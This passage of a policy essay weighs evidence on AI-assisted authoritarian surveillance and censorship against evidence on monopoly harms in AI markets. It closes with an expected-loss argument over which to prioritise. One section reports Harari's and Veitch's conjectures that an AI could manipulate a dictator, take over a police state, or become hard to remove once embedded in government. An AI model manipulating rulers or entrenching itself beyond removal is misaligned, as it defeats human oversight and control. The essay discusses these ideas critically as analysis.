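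Pei says the technology is easier to evade than human informants. A hat or mask makes it hard for cameras to recognise a face, and wrapping a phone in foil stops the police from tracking it, but people don't know which of their colleagues is an informant. The mask example is weaker now because during the pandemic companies began selling software that recognises masked faces. Pei's more important criticism is that the system monitors known threats but cannot foresee unknown ones, which is close to Anastasopoulos and Lian's distinction between identifying and predicting.

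He thinks the technology makes the Chinese system more powerful than the Stasi, because the police in Shanghai can locate a traveller from Beijing as soon as she turns on her phone. But he rejects the idea that it saves money. Cameras need constant cleaning in a dusty country, and equipment needs upgrading. Local governments pay for 85% of domestic security and are short of money, so an economic slump would cut the budget just as it produced more people to watch. Beraja and colleagues found that police hired fewer people after buying face recognition, which is evidence against his view on savings, at least for police departments.

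Language models and agents could weaken Pei's argument, since he was describing a system built before they were very useful. They can certainly read more cheaply than people can. Reports published in 2025 by OpenAI and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute show that some people want to use models for surveillance or censorship, but neither organisation measured how much labour this saves. The claim that agents could replace most informants is still conjecture, and it is least plausible for private conversations with no phone in the room.

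The police must also act on what they learn. Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that surveillance does not guarantee enforcement, because a regime's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. Forethought and Amodei would answer that machines may one day do the enforcing, but that forecast depends on robots and weapons that no army yet has.

Dependence on people also affects which countries gain most from AI. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, think AI matters less to China, which spent decades building a network of neighbourhood committees and local officials, than to governments that can now buy a ready-made surveillance system. They mention both Myanmar's military rulers and elected governments in Sri Lanka, Indonesia and the Philippines. Their argument makes sense for cameras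 and databases, but if Pei is right, a government that buys the equipment and lacks the informants will get much less than China has.

### What rulers can learn from frightened people

Total control over belief would require rulers to know what people believe. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that AI may make this harder. People in a dictatorship hide their opinions, and officials falsify the figures their careers depend on. A model that learns from such data will repeat its errors, and leaders may trust the output more because it looks objective. If police train a model on arrest records, for example, it will tend to flag the groups they already distrust, and the resulting arrests will seem to confirm its predictions. Democracies have this problem too, but people affected by it can complain in public or go to court.

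This argument had not been tested, and Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, calls its claims "plausibility claims". He thinks the political scientist Eddie Yang has since supplied better evidence. Yang obtained the model that a Chinese social media company used to score posts for political sensitivity and applied it to 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI censored less accurately where there had been more past censorship and repression. Its performance fell further in a crisis, when people say what they really think. A censor's model is trained on what people dare to post, so its training data contains few examples of what they write when they stop being afraid.

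Giving the model more censored posts hardly helped, but accuracy improved significantly when Yang added posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which the Chinese state does not censor. Any government that can collect data from freer countries can therefore use this remedy, and *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang 2023) argues that this gives autocracies an advantage. Yang's later conference paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, still describes the lack of useful data as a fundamental limitation.

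Newer language models may reduce the problem, because they learn from huge amounts of text, much of it written where people can speak freely. A censor who uses one starts with some of the knowledge that Yang had to add. Nobody will know how much difference this makes until somebody repeats his experiment with a current model.

Yang's experiment also tests only whether censors can recognise dangerous posts. A ruler cannot learn from foreign text how angry people are in a particular county. Farrell notes that autocrats have long used secret opinion polls and petitions to find this out, and the everyday reports of China's informants serve the same purpose.

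Ignorance of public discontent may not always hurt the ruler. The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that repression makes an autocrat less secure by hiding discontent, which he called the "dictator's dilemma". In *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) examine this with a formal model in which heavy repression leaves the dictator's popularity unclear to the opposition too. People who don't know how many others share their anger have good reason to stay at home. This shared ignorance may therefore make a crisis less likely to start, even if it also lets one surprise the ruler.

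### The panopticon bluff

Surveillance might control people even if it worked badly. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a round prison, the panopticon, in which one guard could look into any cell. The guard did not have to watch everybody, because each prisoner would behave as if he were being watched. Anastasopoulos and Lian think that governments and technology companies exploit the same effect by exaggerating what AI can do, a tactic the two researchers call the "panopticon bluff". People then censor themselves far more than the state's real ability to monitor them warrants. If this is right, high error rates and missing data matter much less.

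Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the bluff to fail eventually. People who pretend to be loyal mislead the government about the level of discontent, and when the public sees the system make mistakes, as in Henan or Tehran, fear can turn into anger. They support this with research on "algorithm aversion", people's tendency to become less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make an error. But deciding whether to follow a program's advice is very different from deciding whether to risk arrest. Someone who has seen a camera miss a protester may still be afraid of being caught.

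Chen and Zhan's finding that compliance faded in China is better evidence that fear wears off, though it concerned everyday rules. Iranian women's continued defiance is more recent evidence of the same thing. No comparable evidence from 2025 or 2026 supports the opposite claim, that poor surveillance can frighten people indefinitely. Pei says, however, that most Chinese people are unaware of much of the surveillance around them, and that those who do notice it often think it prevents crime. People can't be obeying because of surveillance they don't know about. Poor surveillance probably frightens activists most, because they think about surveillance most.

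### What China's social credit system does

The system with the most exaggerated reputation is probably China's social credit system. A review in Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* describes a future in which algorithms monitor people's behaviour and rate them for conformity, and adds that China already enforces "just such a system". This is wrong in several ways:

- **There is no national score for every citizen.** "Social credit" is a label for many separate lists and schemes, which courts, ministries and cities run under different rules. A large part of it regulates companies.
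- **The best-known penalty comes from a court list.** The courts publish the names of people who have failed to obey a judgment, usually by not paying a debt they could afford. Those people cannot buy plane or high-speed train tickets until they comply.
- **Point schemes were local experiments.** The city of Rongcheng gave each resident 1,000 points to start with, then added some for good deeds such as volunteering and took some away for offences such as traffic violations.
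- **Little of this needs AI.** A clerk can add a debtor to a list, and a ticket office can check the list with an ordinary database search.

Farrell and colleagues say China's social credit system resembles American credit reporting more than it does an Orwellian state. That comparison goes a little too far, because the Chinese court list can stop a debtor from boarding a train, which American lenders cannot do. The list can also reach critics of the government. The journalist Liu Hu, who had reported on official corruption, could not buy a plane ticket after he lost a defamation case. Pei thinks social credit is technically much harder to implement than "grid management", in which a paid attendant with a phone app patrols an area of about 1,000 people and reports problems. The grids, which officials present as a way to improve public safety, are probably the closest thing China has to continuous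 observation of ordinary neighbourhoods, and they depend on human attendants.

### Whether AI could make dictatorships weaker

Some writers go further and argue that AI threatens the dictators who use it. In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned, in the essay that provoked Farrell, that AI could turn the concentration of information from a weakness of dictatorships into a decisive advantage. In a later interview, SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari says that dictatorships are far more vulnerable than democracies to a takeover by algorithms. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president could still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. A dictator has removed most such obstacles, so an AI that influenced him would face much less opposition.

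*Algorithmic A-Legality*, by the legal scholar Scott Veitch, makes a related point about punishment. States control people partly by threatening sanctions, but the threat of prison does not deter an autonomous AI agent. Such agents also become harder to remove as governments build them into their basic functions, and Veitch thinks that authoritarian states are "just as vulnerable" to this as democracies. His argument is legal and philosophical, and he gives no example of a dictatorship that has lost control in this way. Harari's argument is also conjecture. Even if both are right about the danger to the ruler, his subjects might gain nothing, because an AI system that took over a police state could keep it running.

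A more hopeful version of the argument is that ordinary people will use AI against their rulers. In *Will AI create permanent dictatorships*, Truex reports the view that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude could undermine dictatorships because they are hard to censor, and cites a *Wall Street Journal* editorial predicting that AI will subvert communism. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute found censorship in Chinese models, which is evidence against this view, since even imperfect censorship can make a chatbot a poor source of political news.

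Carrozza and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that AI has neither given established autocracies total control nor weakened them. They rely partly on the China Dissent Monitor, which counts protests and has recorded rising dissent even as surveillance has grown. A slowing economy could explain the rise, and the project can't count the protests that surveillance prevented, as Carrozza and colleagues partly acknowledge. Many of the protests are about unpaid wages, seized land or pollution. An authoritarian government can tolerate such disputes and may even learn from them, but their persistence suggests that the Chinese state has not achieved total control.

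## The harms of monopoly in AI and how well each is evidenced

El Louadi's argument for dealing with the technology companies first depends on actual harm to people, because a firm can be enormous without hurting anyone.

Market power is a firm's ability to raise its prices, worsen its terms or exclude rivals without losing its position. A bakery that doubles its prices loses its customers to the bakery next door, but a firm with market power keeps most of its customers because leaving is impossible, expensive or inconvenient. The harm may be higher prices, worse products, or inventions that nobody finances because the dominant firm would copy them.

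Proving such damage means comparing what happened with what would have happened under competition, and nobody can observe the second. Under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against monopoly, the government must prove that a firm has monopoly power and that the firm gained or kept that power by excluding rivals, not by having a better product. Size and high prices alone are legal. A court ruling against a firm is therefore much better evidence of harm than its market share.

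### Chips, clouds, models and agents

AI reaches the public through four layers of business. Specialised chips do the calculations, cloud companies rent out data centres full of them, developers use them to train models, and businesses build products and agents on the models. AI Now Institute's *The AI Supply Chain* reports that Alvaro Bedoya, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said big technology companies own or control most of the resources needed at every layer. How a firm could gain market power differs from layer to layer.

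Nvidia sells most AI chips. A competitor has to spend billions on design before it sells anything. Switching to its chips would also take customers time and money, because much of the AI software written since 2007 for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, needs rewriting and testing before it runs well on another chip. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia kept about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products. A monopolist would earn a margin that high, but another firm might too if demand exceeded what the factories could make. Google and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, also have an alternative because they design their own chips.

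Most developers can't afford their own data centres, so they rent computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. To switch provider, they have to adapt their software to different services and sometimes pay a fee to move their data out. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched provider each year and that competition was not working well. This is fairly strong evidence because it comes from a regulator's long investigation, but it covers cloud computing in general, and companies had trouble leaving their cloud provider well before they wanted to run language models there.

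The main source of market power in AI models is the cost of training, which is the same however many people use the model. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $10 a year to run for each user. A developer with 100 million users spends a total of $20 per user, and one with 10 million users spends $110. The larger developer can make a good profit by charging $50, a price at which the smaller one would lose money.

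Developers also sell access to their models to other companies, whose applications may compete with the developer's own. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a policy report from Vanderbilt University, describes this as a conflict of interest and recommends a neutrality rule like the one once proposed for broadband providers. For example, a developer could give a legal start-up slower service to promote its own legal assistant. The incentive is clear, but the developer would also lose a paying customer to another model.

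In the layer closest to the public, power comes from distribution. People tend to keep whatever assistant comes with their phone, and a company that already owns the phone's operating system or the office software can add its assistant at almost no cost. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that the big technology firms are using their control of computing, data and distribution to dominate AI. It is uncertain whether they will succeed, but two American judges have found that Google broke the law by using similar methods in older markets.

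### Google's search monopoly

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general web search and in the text advertisements that appear with the results. Google handled about 90% of American searches. In 2021 it paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks $26.3 billion to make its search engine the default.

A search engine improves with data on what people search for and which results they click. The default contracts gave Google most searches, which made its results better and its advertising more profitable, and the profits paid for the next contracts. In his remedies ruling, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta wrote that the contracts had kept rivals from getting the data they needed to compete, discouraged new firms from entering, and allowed Google to earn monopoly profits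 on its text advertisements. Advertisers bore that cost directly and presumably passed some of it on to their customers.

Google says it won on merit. It argues in its appeal that there is no evidence Apple or Mozilla would have chosen another search engine without the contracts, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026). This may well be true, because no other search engine was as good, but according to Mehta's findings, the contracts were part of the reason the others were worse.

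Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He also let it go on paying for default placement, because he thought that a ban would do substantial harm to the companies that receive the money. What he did order was meant to help competitors catch up:

- Google may not sign exclusive contracts for its search engine, browser or AI assistant.
- It must give "qualified competitors" parts of its search index and data on how people use its results.
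- It must sell them its search results. A competitor may use these for at most 40% of its American queries in the first year, and for fewer later, so that it has to build a search engine of its own.

### What the search remedy says about generative AI

At the trial over Google's liability, no witness described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines. The first witness at the later remedies hearing did, and Mehta wrote that the technology had "changed the course of this case". He thought chatbots might finally give Google serious competition, although they were not yet close to replacing search engines. He also wanted to keep Google from extending its dominance in search to chatbots.

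The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) also covers AI products, as a precaution. Google may not require phone makers to install its Gemini app in order to get the Play app store. Any deal that makes Gemini the default assistant must end within a year and leave the partner free to promote a competitor. Qualified competitors can use the data they get from Google in AI products as well as in search engines. Judge Mehta did not rule that Google had monopolised generative AI, and Google told him that the field was highly competitive.

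Critics doubt that the precautions will work. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, points out that nobody can outbid Google for default placement, and that Apple agreed to build Gemini into its assistant, Siri, shortly after the final judgment. The deal is consistent with the fear that Google will repeat in AI what it did in search, but Apple may also have chosen Gemini because it thought it was the best model available. The one-year limit on default deals should also give competitors another chance sooner than before.

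The remedies have so far changed very little. They took effect in February 2026, but at a hearing that October Mehta was worried that the data-sharing was still not ready, according to *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026). Google also wants the appeals court to exclude companies such as OpenAI from the data because their products did not exist in the period the case covered. In November the technical committee that oversees the remedies said that Google could feasibly supply search results to AI companies while preventing "grounding", according to *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026). Grounding means feeding the results to a model so that it can base its answers on them. A chatbot company would probably want the results mainly for this purpose, so the restriction could make them much less useful to it.

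The Justice Department and most of the states that sued think the remedies are too weak and have also appealed, according to Verdict's *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case*. The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027, Perlman (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*. Until the court rules, the finding that Google broke the law stands but is not final.

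### Advertising technology and Meta

Websites that sell advertising use an ad server to decide which advertisement fills each space, and an exchange to auction the space to advertisers. Google owns the leading ad server and the leading exchange. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised both markets, mainly by requiring websites that wanted proper access to its exchange to use its ad server too.

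The harm in this case can be roughly measured in money. Google's exchange keeps 20% of the money that passes through it. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* reports that a government expert estimated that ending just one of Google's pricing rules would cut this to about 16.6%, in line with other exchanges. On $100 of advertising, the difference is $3.40, which would otherwise go to the website or stay with the advertiser. Because the government was the one suing, its expert's estimate may somewhat overstate the harm.

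In September 2026 Brinkema declined to make Google sell the exchange, calling that step "incredibly messy and highly risky," as quoted in National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*. Google must instead stop tying the products and let competing ad servers receive bids from its exchange on equal terms. A monitor who can inspect Google's source code will oversee compliance. By mid-November the two sides were still working out the final judgment, and Google had said it planned to appeal the finding of liability, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*.

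The FTC sued Meta in 2020, arguing that it had kept a monopoly in personal social networking by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, before either could become a serious competitor. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that Meta had no monopoly. The FTC appealed in January 2026 (Verdict, *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions*). The FTC says the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the suit was filed, not when the case came to trial (Koenig 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). Meta replies that the competition it now faces from TikTok and YouTube is what counts.

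The disagreement about dates matters for AI, where markets can change a lot during five years of litigation. If the FTC is right, a monopoly that no longer existed by 2025 may have harmed people in 2020, and the ruling does not settle whether it did. But the case also gives some support to those who think competitors eventually weaken technology monopolies without court intervention.

American antitrust enforcers have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up big technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, with trials of Amazon and Apple still to come. In two of the three cases, the government proved that the company had broken the law but not that a break-up was the right remedy.

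### Pricing software at German petrol stations

AI can also raise prices in markets where no firm has a monopoly. The best evidence comes from German petrol stations, many of which began using software to set their prices around 2017. Suppose one of two stations in a town cuts its price by two cents. If the other takes a day to respond, the first gains extra customers for a day. If software matches the cut within minutes, the first gains almost no customers and earns two cents less on every litre. Programs that learn from experience may therefore stop cutting prices, and both stations then charge more without anyone agreeing to it.

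Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for this effect in the price changes that German stations must report to the authorities almost as they happen. No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the economists inferred it from sudden, lasting changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a competitor. They counted a station as a user if it showed at least two such changes close together.

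Stations might adopt software because their local market is changing, and that change could also affect their margins. To account for this, the economists used the decisions of each brand's headquarters. If a brand introduces software across the country, its station in a given town becomes more likely to adopt it for reasons that have little to do with that town.

Adopting the software raised margins, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. In a 2020 version of the study, the estimated increase was about 9% for stations with competitors, and 28% where both stations in a two-station market used the software. Assuming a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase is a little over 2 cents a litre.

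The pattern of the gains is more persuasive than their size. Stations with no competitors did not gain, although they should have if the software merely helped stations judge what customers would pay. In the 2020 version, margins also took about a year to start rising, which is consistent with programs slowly learning not to undercut each other. The main weakness is that the economists had to guess who used the software and could not see how the programs worked. The study is good evidence that automated pricing can weaken competition, but it is no evidence of a monopoly in AI, because the firms that gained were ordinary petrol stations.

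### RealPage and American rents

RealPage is a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued it, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords, who were in effect sharing information through it when they should have been undercutting one another. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

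The company agreed to settle in November 2025. Under the proposed terms, it would stop using competitors' private data less than a year old and accept a monitor, without admitting to breaking the law. A settlement shows what a company will accept to end a lawsuit, so it is weaker evidence than the rulings against Google.

Economists have tried to measure the software's effect on rents. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings using it behaved more as if they were coordinating than as if each were maximising its own profit, and estimated the cost at about $25 a month per flat. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the average cost at $70 a month. Both estimates depend heavily on assumptions about what rents would have been without the software. Calder-Wang and Kim also found that the software made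 landlords quicker to cut rents when demand fell, which may be a legitimate benefit.

The alleged harm comes from pooling data. A much simpler program, or a consultant with a spreadsheet and access to everyone's rents, could have done something similar, though not for millions of flats every day.

### Competition between models

The evidence from the model layer mostly points away from monopoly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes in which model was most capable between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. In search, by contrast, Mehta found that Google's contracts had effectively frozen the market for more than a decade.

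Prices have fallen as well. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracks the price of using a model that matches GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a standard test of knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. This does not prove the market is competitive, because a monopolist that always charged double its costs would cut its price just as fast if its costs fell as much. The figures are also for a fixed level of ability, and the best model at any time can stay expensive.

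Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are probably the best protection against overcharging. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they were about three months behind the leading models on average. A developer that raised its prices sharply would lose the customers who could manage with a model three months behind. This protection is weaker for tasks that require the newest model, and people who run an open model still have to rent or buy chips.

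In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, observes that the list of important firms has hardly changed since 2023: Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, the last two backed by larger companies. This is compatible with Epoch AI's count, since these firms can overtake one another many times without any outsider joining them. But customers are much better off with six firms competing for the lead than with one. Any problem in this layer is more likely to come from how much the developers depend on the companies that supply their computing.

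### Cloud partnerships and Hugging Face

The FTC used its legal powers to obtain documents about that dependence. Its January 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, examined Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The cloud companies received shares of revenue or equity and some rights of consultation and control. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The cloud companies could also learn technical and commercial secrets unavailable to other firms.

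The FTC's staff thought that such deals could make it harder for a developer to change cloud provider and for other developers to get computing power. They did not conclude that anybody had broken the law or that customers had paid more. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon, its investor's main competitor. This suggests that the deals restricted the biggest developer less than they appeared to, though a small developer would have far less bargaining power.

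A newer concern is Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, the website where developers publish and download most open-weight models. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed the $12.93 billion price and promised to leave the site open. The leading seller of AI chips would then own the main place to find models that might run on competitors' chips. It could make models tuned for its own hardware easier to find, or see early which competing chips were becoming popular.

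Nvidia also has a good reason to keep its promise, because free models create demand for chips. Nobody has shown any harm from the purchase, though it is too recent for much evidence either way. The purchase matters because the strongest protection against overcharging for models now depends partly on the good behaviour of a firm that may have market power in another layer.

### Forecasts about personal agents

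Since the middle of 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have released personal agents that can shop, send emails and make bookings for users. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, published a report on these agents, *New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers*, in November 2026. Colville (2026) summarises the report in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. He expects that if one or a few agents come to dominate, their owners could charge merchants high commissions, steer users towards advertisers, use private data to set each person's prices, and influence which political news people see.

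Max von Thun, who co-wrote the report, explains in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* how this could happen even though people can switch easily between models. He argues that an agent that knows its user's preferences and is connected to her bank, calendar and email is much harder to leave than a chatbot. If setting up a new agent would take her ten hours and she values her time at $20 an hour, her current agent can cost her up to $200 more than a competitor's, in fees or worse deals, before switching is worthwhile. She might never notice the worse deals, because she uses the agent to compare prices.

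Bundling could determine which agent a user gets. Colville counts 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products that the companies' own assistants can draw on. A start-up's agent, even if better, may not be able to read a user's messages or control her phone as well as the preinstalled one.

The forecast is plausible because each step has a precedent. Google used defaults to protect its search engine, and merchants already pay online marketplaces the kind of commissions they would pay agents. But von Thun says that the market for agents "remains competitive" and that many of the harms are only beginning to emerge. The main competitors include OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which owns a phone operating system. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* raises the possibility that AI applications will change competition in digital markets, which could soon make rules written for the old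 platforms out of date. For example, a good agent might make it easier to leave Amazon or Google by comparing shops and search engines for its user.

Europe's Digital Markets Act already addresses part of the danger by putting special duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. According to *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, the owner of a gatekeeper operating system must let people remove a pre-installed agent unless it is essential, and must give other companies' agents the same access to the device as its own. If regulators enforce these duties well, the forecast is less likely to come true in Europe. The American judgment against Google puts similar limits on Google's deals with phone makers, but it doesn't apply to Microsoft or Meta.

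*Artificial Power* argues more broadly that cloud companies profit from AI whether or not their customers do, and that big firms use their hold on other products to spread AI. One of its examples is Google's decision in January 2025 to add Gemini to its office software for businesses and raise the price. This bundling harmed customers who did not want Gemini but paid for it anyway, though others may have thought the new features worth the money.

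Much of the report's evidence concerns harms that could be just as bad if a hundred small companies sold the software, such as employers using it to supervise workers or governments buying faulty systems. The AI Now Institute also argues that the industry is a bubble, citing OpenAI's $5 billion loss. If that is right, some of the power it fears may not last, although the firms with profitable older businesses would probably survive a crash and could buy what was left.

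### Older monopolies and AI

The table sorts the harms by the kind of evidence for them and by where the market power comes from.

| Harm | Best evidence | Source of the power |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker search competitors and dearer search advertising | Court ruling, under appeal | Default contracts for an older product |
| High fees for online advertising | Court ruling; Google plans to appeal | A tie between two older products |
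| Difficulty of leaving a cloud provider | British regulator's finding | Cloud computing in general |
| Dearer petrol | Measured in one country | Pricing software used by competing stations |
| Higher rents | Estimates that differ widely, and a settlement | Landlords' pooled data |
| AI developers' dependence on cloud companies | Contracts that the FTC examined; no measured harm | Cost of computing for AI |
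| Overcharging for models | None; prices and changes of lead suggest competition | Cost of training |
| Exploitation by personal agents | Forecast | Older platforms, and the cost of switching agents |

Courts have found monopolistic harm only in the two Google cases, and both concern businesses that Google built before generative AI existed. The petrol study shows that software can raise prices, but the firms in it do not sell AI. No court or study has yet shown that a monopoly in AI itself has harmed customers. El Louadi is right that harms from powerful technology companies are well documented, but when he applies this point to AI, he relies partly on a forecast, as do the people he criticises.

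His forecast needs fewer new steps than theirs. For an agent monopoly to do harm, companies that already supply phones, browsers and office software would have to repeat with AI agents, which are already on sale, what one of them has done in search. That doesn't settle whether this danger should take priority over less likely but much larger ones.

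## Whether better-evidenced harms should come first

The case for dealing with monopoly before dictatorship has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The harms of monopoly are better evidenced than AI-led totalitarianism.
2. Better-evidenced harms deserve priority.
3. Attention and money are scarce, so concern about one danger takes them away from another.
4. Therefore, calling AI-led totalitarianism a present risk misdirects attention.

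Whether monopoly has the better evidence depends on which claims are compared. The court rulings against Google are much stronger than any evidence that AI has produced a totalitarian state. But no court has yet found harm from a monopoly in AI itself, while the evidence on repression using AI includes leaked detention records from Xinjiang and statistical estimates of how face recognition affects protest in China. It is therefore unfair to compare the best evidence about monopoly with the most ambitious claim about dictatorship.

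### Who makes the argument

El Louadi comes closest to making the full argument that better-evidenced harms should come first. He wants governments to concentrate on risks that are demonstrably present, and says that confusing these with speculative ones does three kinds of damage. First, money goes into rules for a machine that doesn't exist. Second, the largest firms present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety, and so gain immunity from antitrust and privacy law. Third, the public accepts present harms in order to avoid an apocalypse. He calls these consequences observable but measures none of them. "Immunity" is an exaggeration, since Google lost two antitrust cases in 2024 and 2025, when warnings about superintelligence were already prominent.

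AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, published the position paper by Loi and colleagues. The paper's firmest claim is that treating speculative disasters as calculable draws attention and resources away from concrete harms. Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship programme also placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence that people who worry about the long term have money and access, but it doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to antitrust or data protection.

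Loi and colleagues are less committed to putting the best-evidenced harms first. They say they take long-term risks seriously, and they describe a path to catastrophe in which violations of human rights erode democracy, countries then fail to coordinate, and humanity can't deal with existential threats when they come. They think this path is about as plausible as misaligned AI. They suspect a bias against such complex paths but concede that this needs empirical research. By El Louadi's standard, their path is speculative too, and its first half, the erosion of rights and democracy, resembles what people who worry about AI-led totalitarianism fear.

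Both works attack predictions of superintelligence or extinction, not of dictatorship, and many critics who share their view also fear surveillance. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay that mostly sides with the critics, lists surveillance, misinformation and inequity among the harms that regulators should return to. El Louadi quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, as naming surveillance among the ways AI already hurts people. Such critics would probably accept that AI-assisted repression is happening and reject only the claim that it leads to total and lasting control.

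### The quarrel behind it

The argument comes from a dispute among AI researchers that has little to do with dictatorship. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers who study harms such as biased decisions objected that the letter emphasised speculative risks and ignored damage the industry was already doing.

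*Views on AI aren't binary* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI. The two sides also have different values. Researchers of future dangers tend to want to protect the greatest number of people, including later generations. Researchers of immediate harms want to help the people who are already worst off, and some of them suspect that elites worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI likely to reach them. Their opponents compare work on biased algorithms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The paper stresses that these are stereotypes and that many researchers fit neither. Both groups fear that flaws built into the technology now will be harder to fix later.

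El Louadi thinks talk of extinction serves the big companies, but talk of present harms can serve them too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, as saying that current problems with AI deserve our full attention. At the time, the US government was suing Meta, alleging that it held an illegal monopoly.

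### An expected-loss calculation

Invented numbers show what is wrong with always putting the best-evidenced harm first. Suppose that monopoly will certainly do 10 units of harm, and that there is a 1% chance of a totalitarian order that would do 2,000 units:

monopoly: 1 × 10 = 10

totalitarian order: 0.01 × 2,000 = 20

The uncertain harm has twice the expected loss. The two expected losses would be equal if its probability were 0.5%, because 0.005 × 2,000 = 10. Now suppose we know only that the probability is between 0.01% and 5%.

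| Probability of the totalitarian order | Expected loss | Compared with monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | One-fiftieth |
| 0.1% | 2 | One-fifth |
| 0.5% | 10 | Equal |
| 1% | 20 | Twice |
| 5% | 100 | Ten times |

An official who has to choose needs a single number from this range, and her priorities can depend on how she picks it. Suppose she thinks every tenfold step in the range is equally likely, so that 0.01% to 0.1% is as likely as 0.1% to 1%. The median is then about 0.22%, which gives an expected loss of 4.5 and puts monopoly first. The average is about 0.8%, because the high values pull it up, and that gives an expected loss of 16. The average is the correct figure for calculating an expected loss, so being very unsure about a huge harm can raise its priority.

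Loi and colleagues distrust this kind of result. They argue that expected-value calculations work best with observed frequencies, such as those of coin flips, whereas the probability of an unprecedented event involving AI is a personal judgement. Averaging experts' judgements produces a number that looks more scientific than it is. In their example, multiplying a 1% chance by the interests of a virtually infinite number of future people gives a result that outweighs any present concern.

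That is a good objection to arguments with infinite stakes, which are versions of Pascal's wager. It is weaker against the calculation here, because the loss is finite and monopoly would come first if the probability of the totalitarian order were low enough. Refusing to name a probability doesn't avoid the problem. If money were equally effective against both dangers, a government that spent all of it on monopoly would be acting as if the chance of the totalitarian order were below 0.5%.

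Critics would do better to argue that AI-led totalitarianism is unlikely than that the evidence for it is thin. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes this kind of argument about threats from AI itself, saying that doubts about their likelihood make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. Reasons to think totalitarianism unlikely include false positives, the cost of informants and the many steps a ruler would have to complete.

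### Why some harms have better evidence

Evidence of a danger may be thin because the danger is unlikely, because it is hard to study, or because somebody is hiding it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a policy based only on existing evidence will systematically neglect harms that are hard to measure or have no precedent. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before the tenth.

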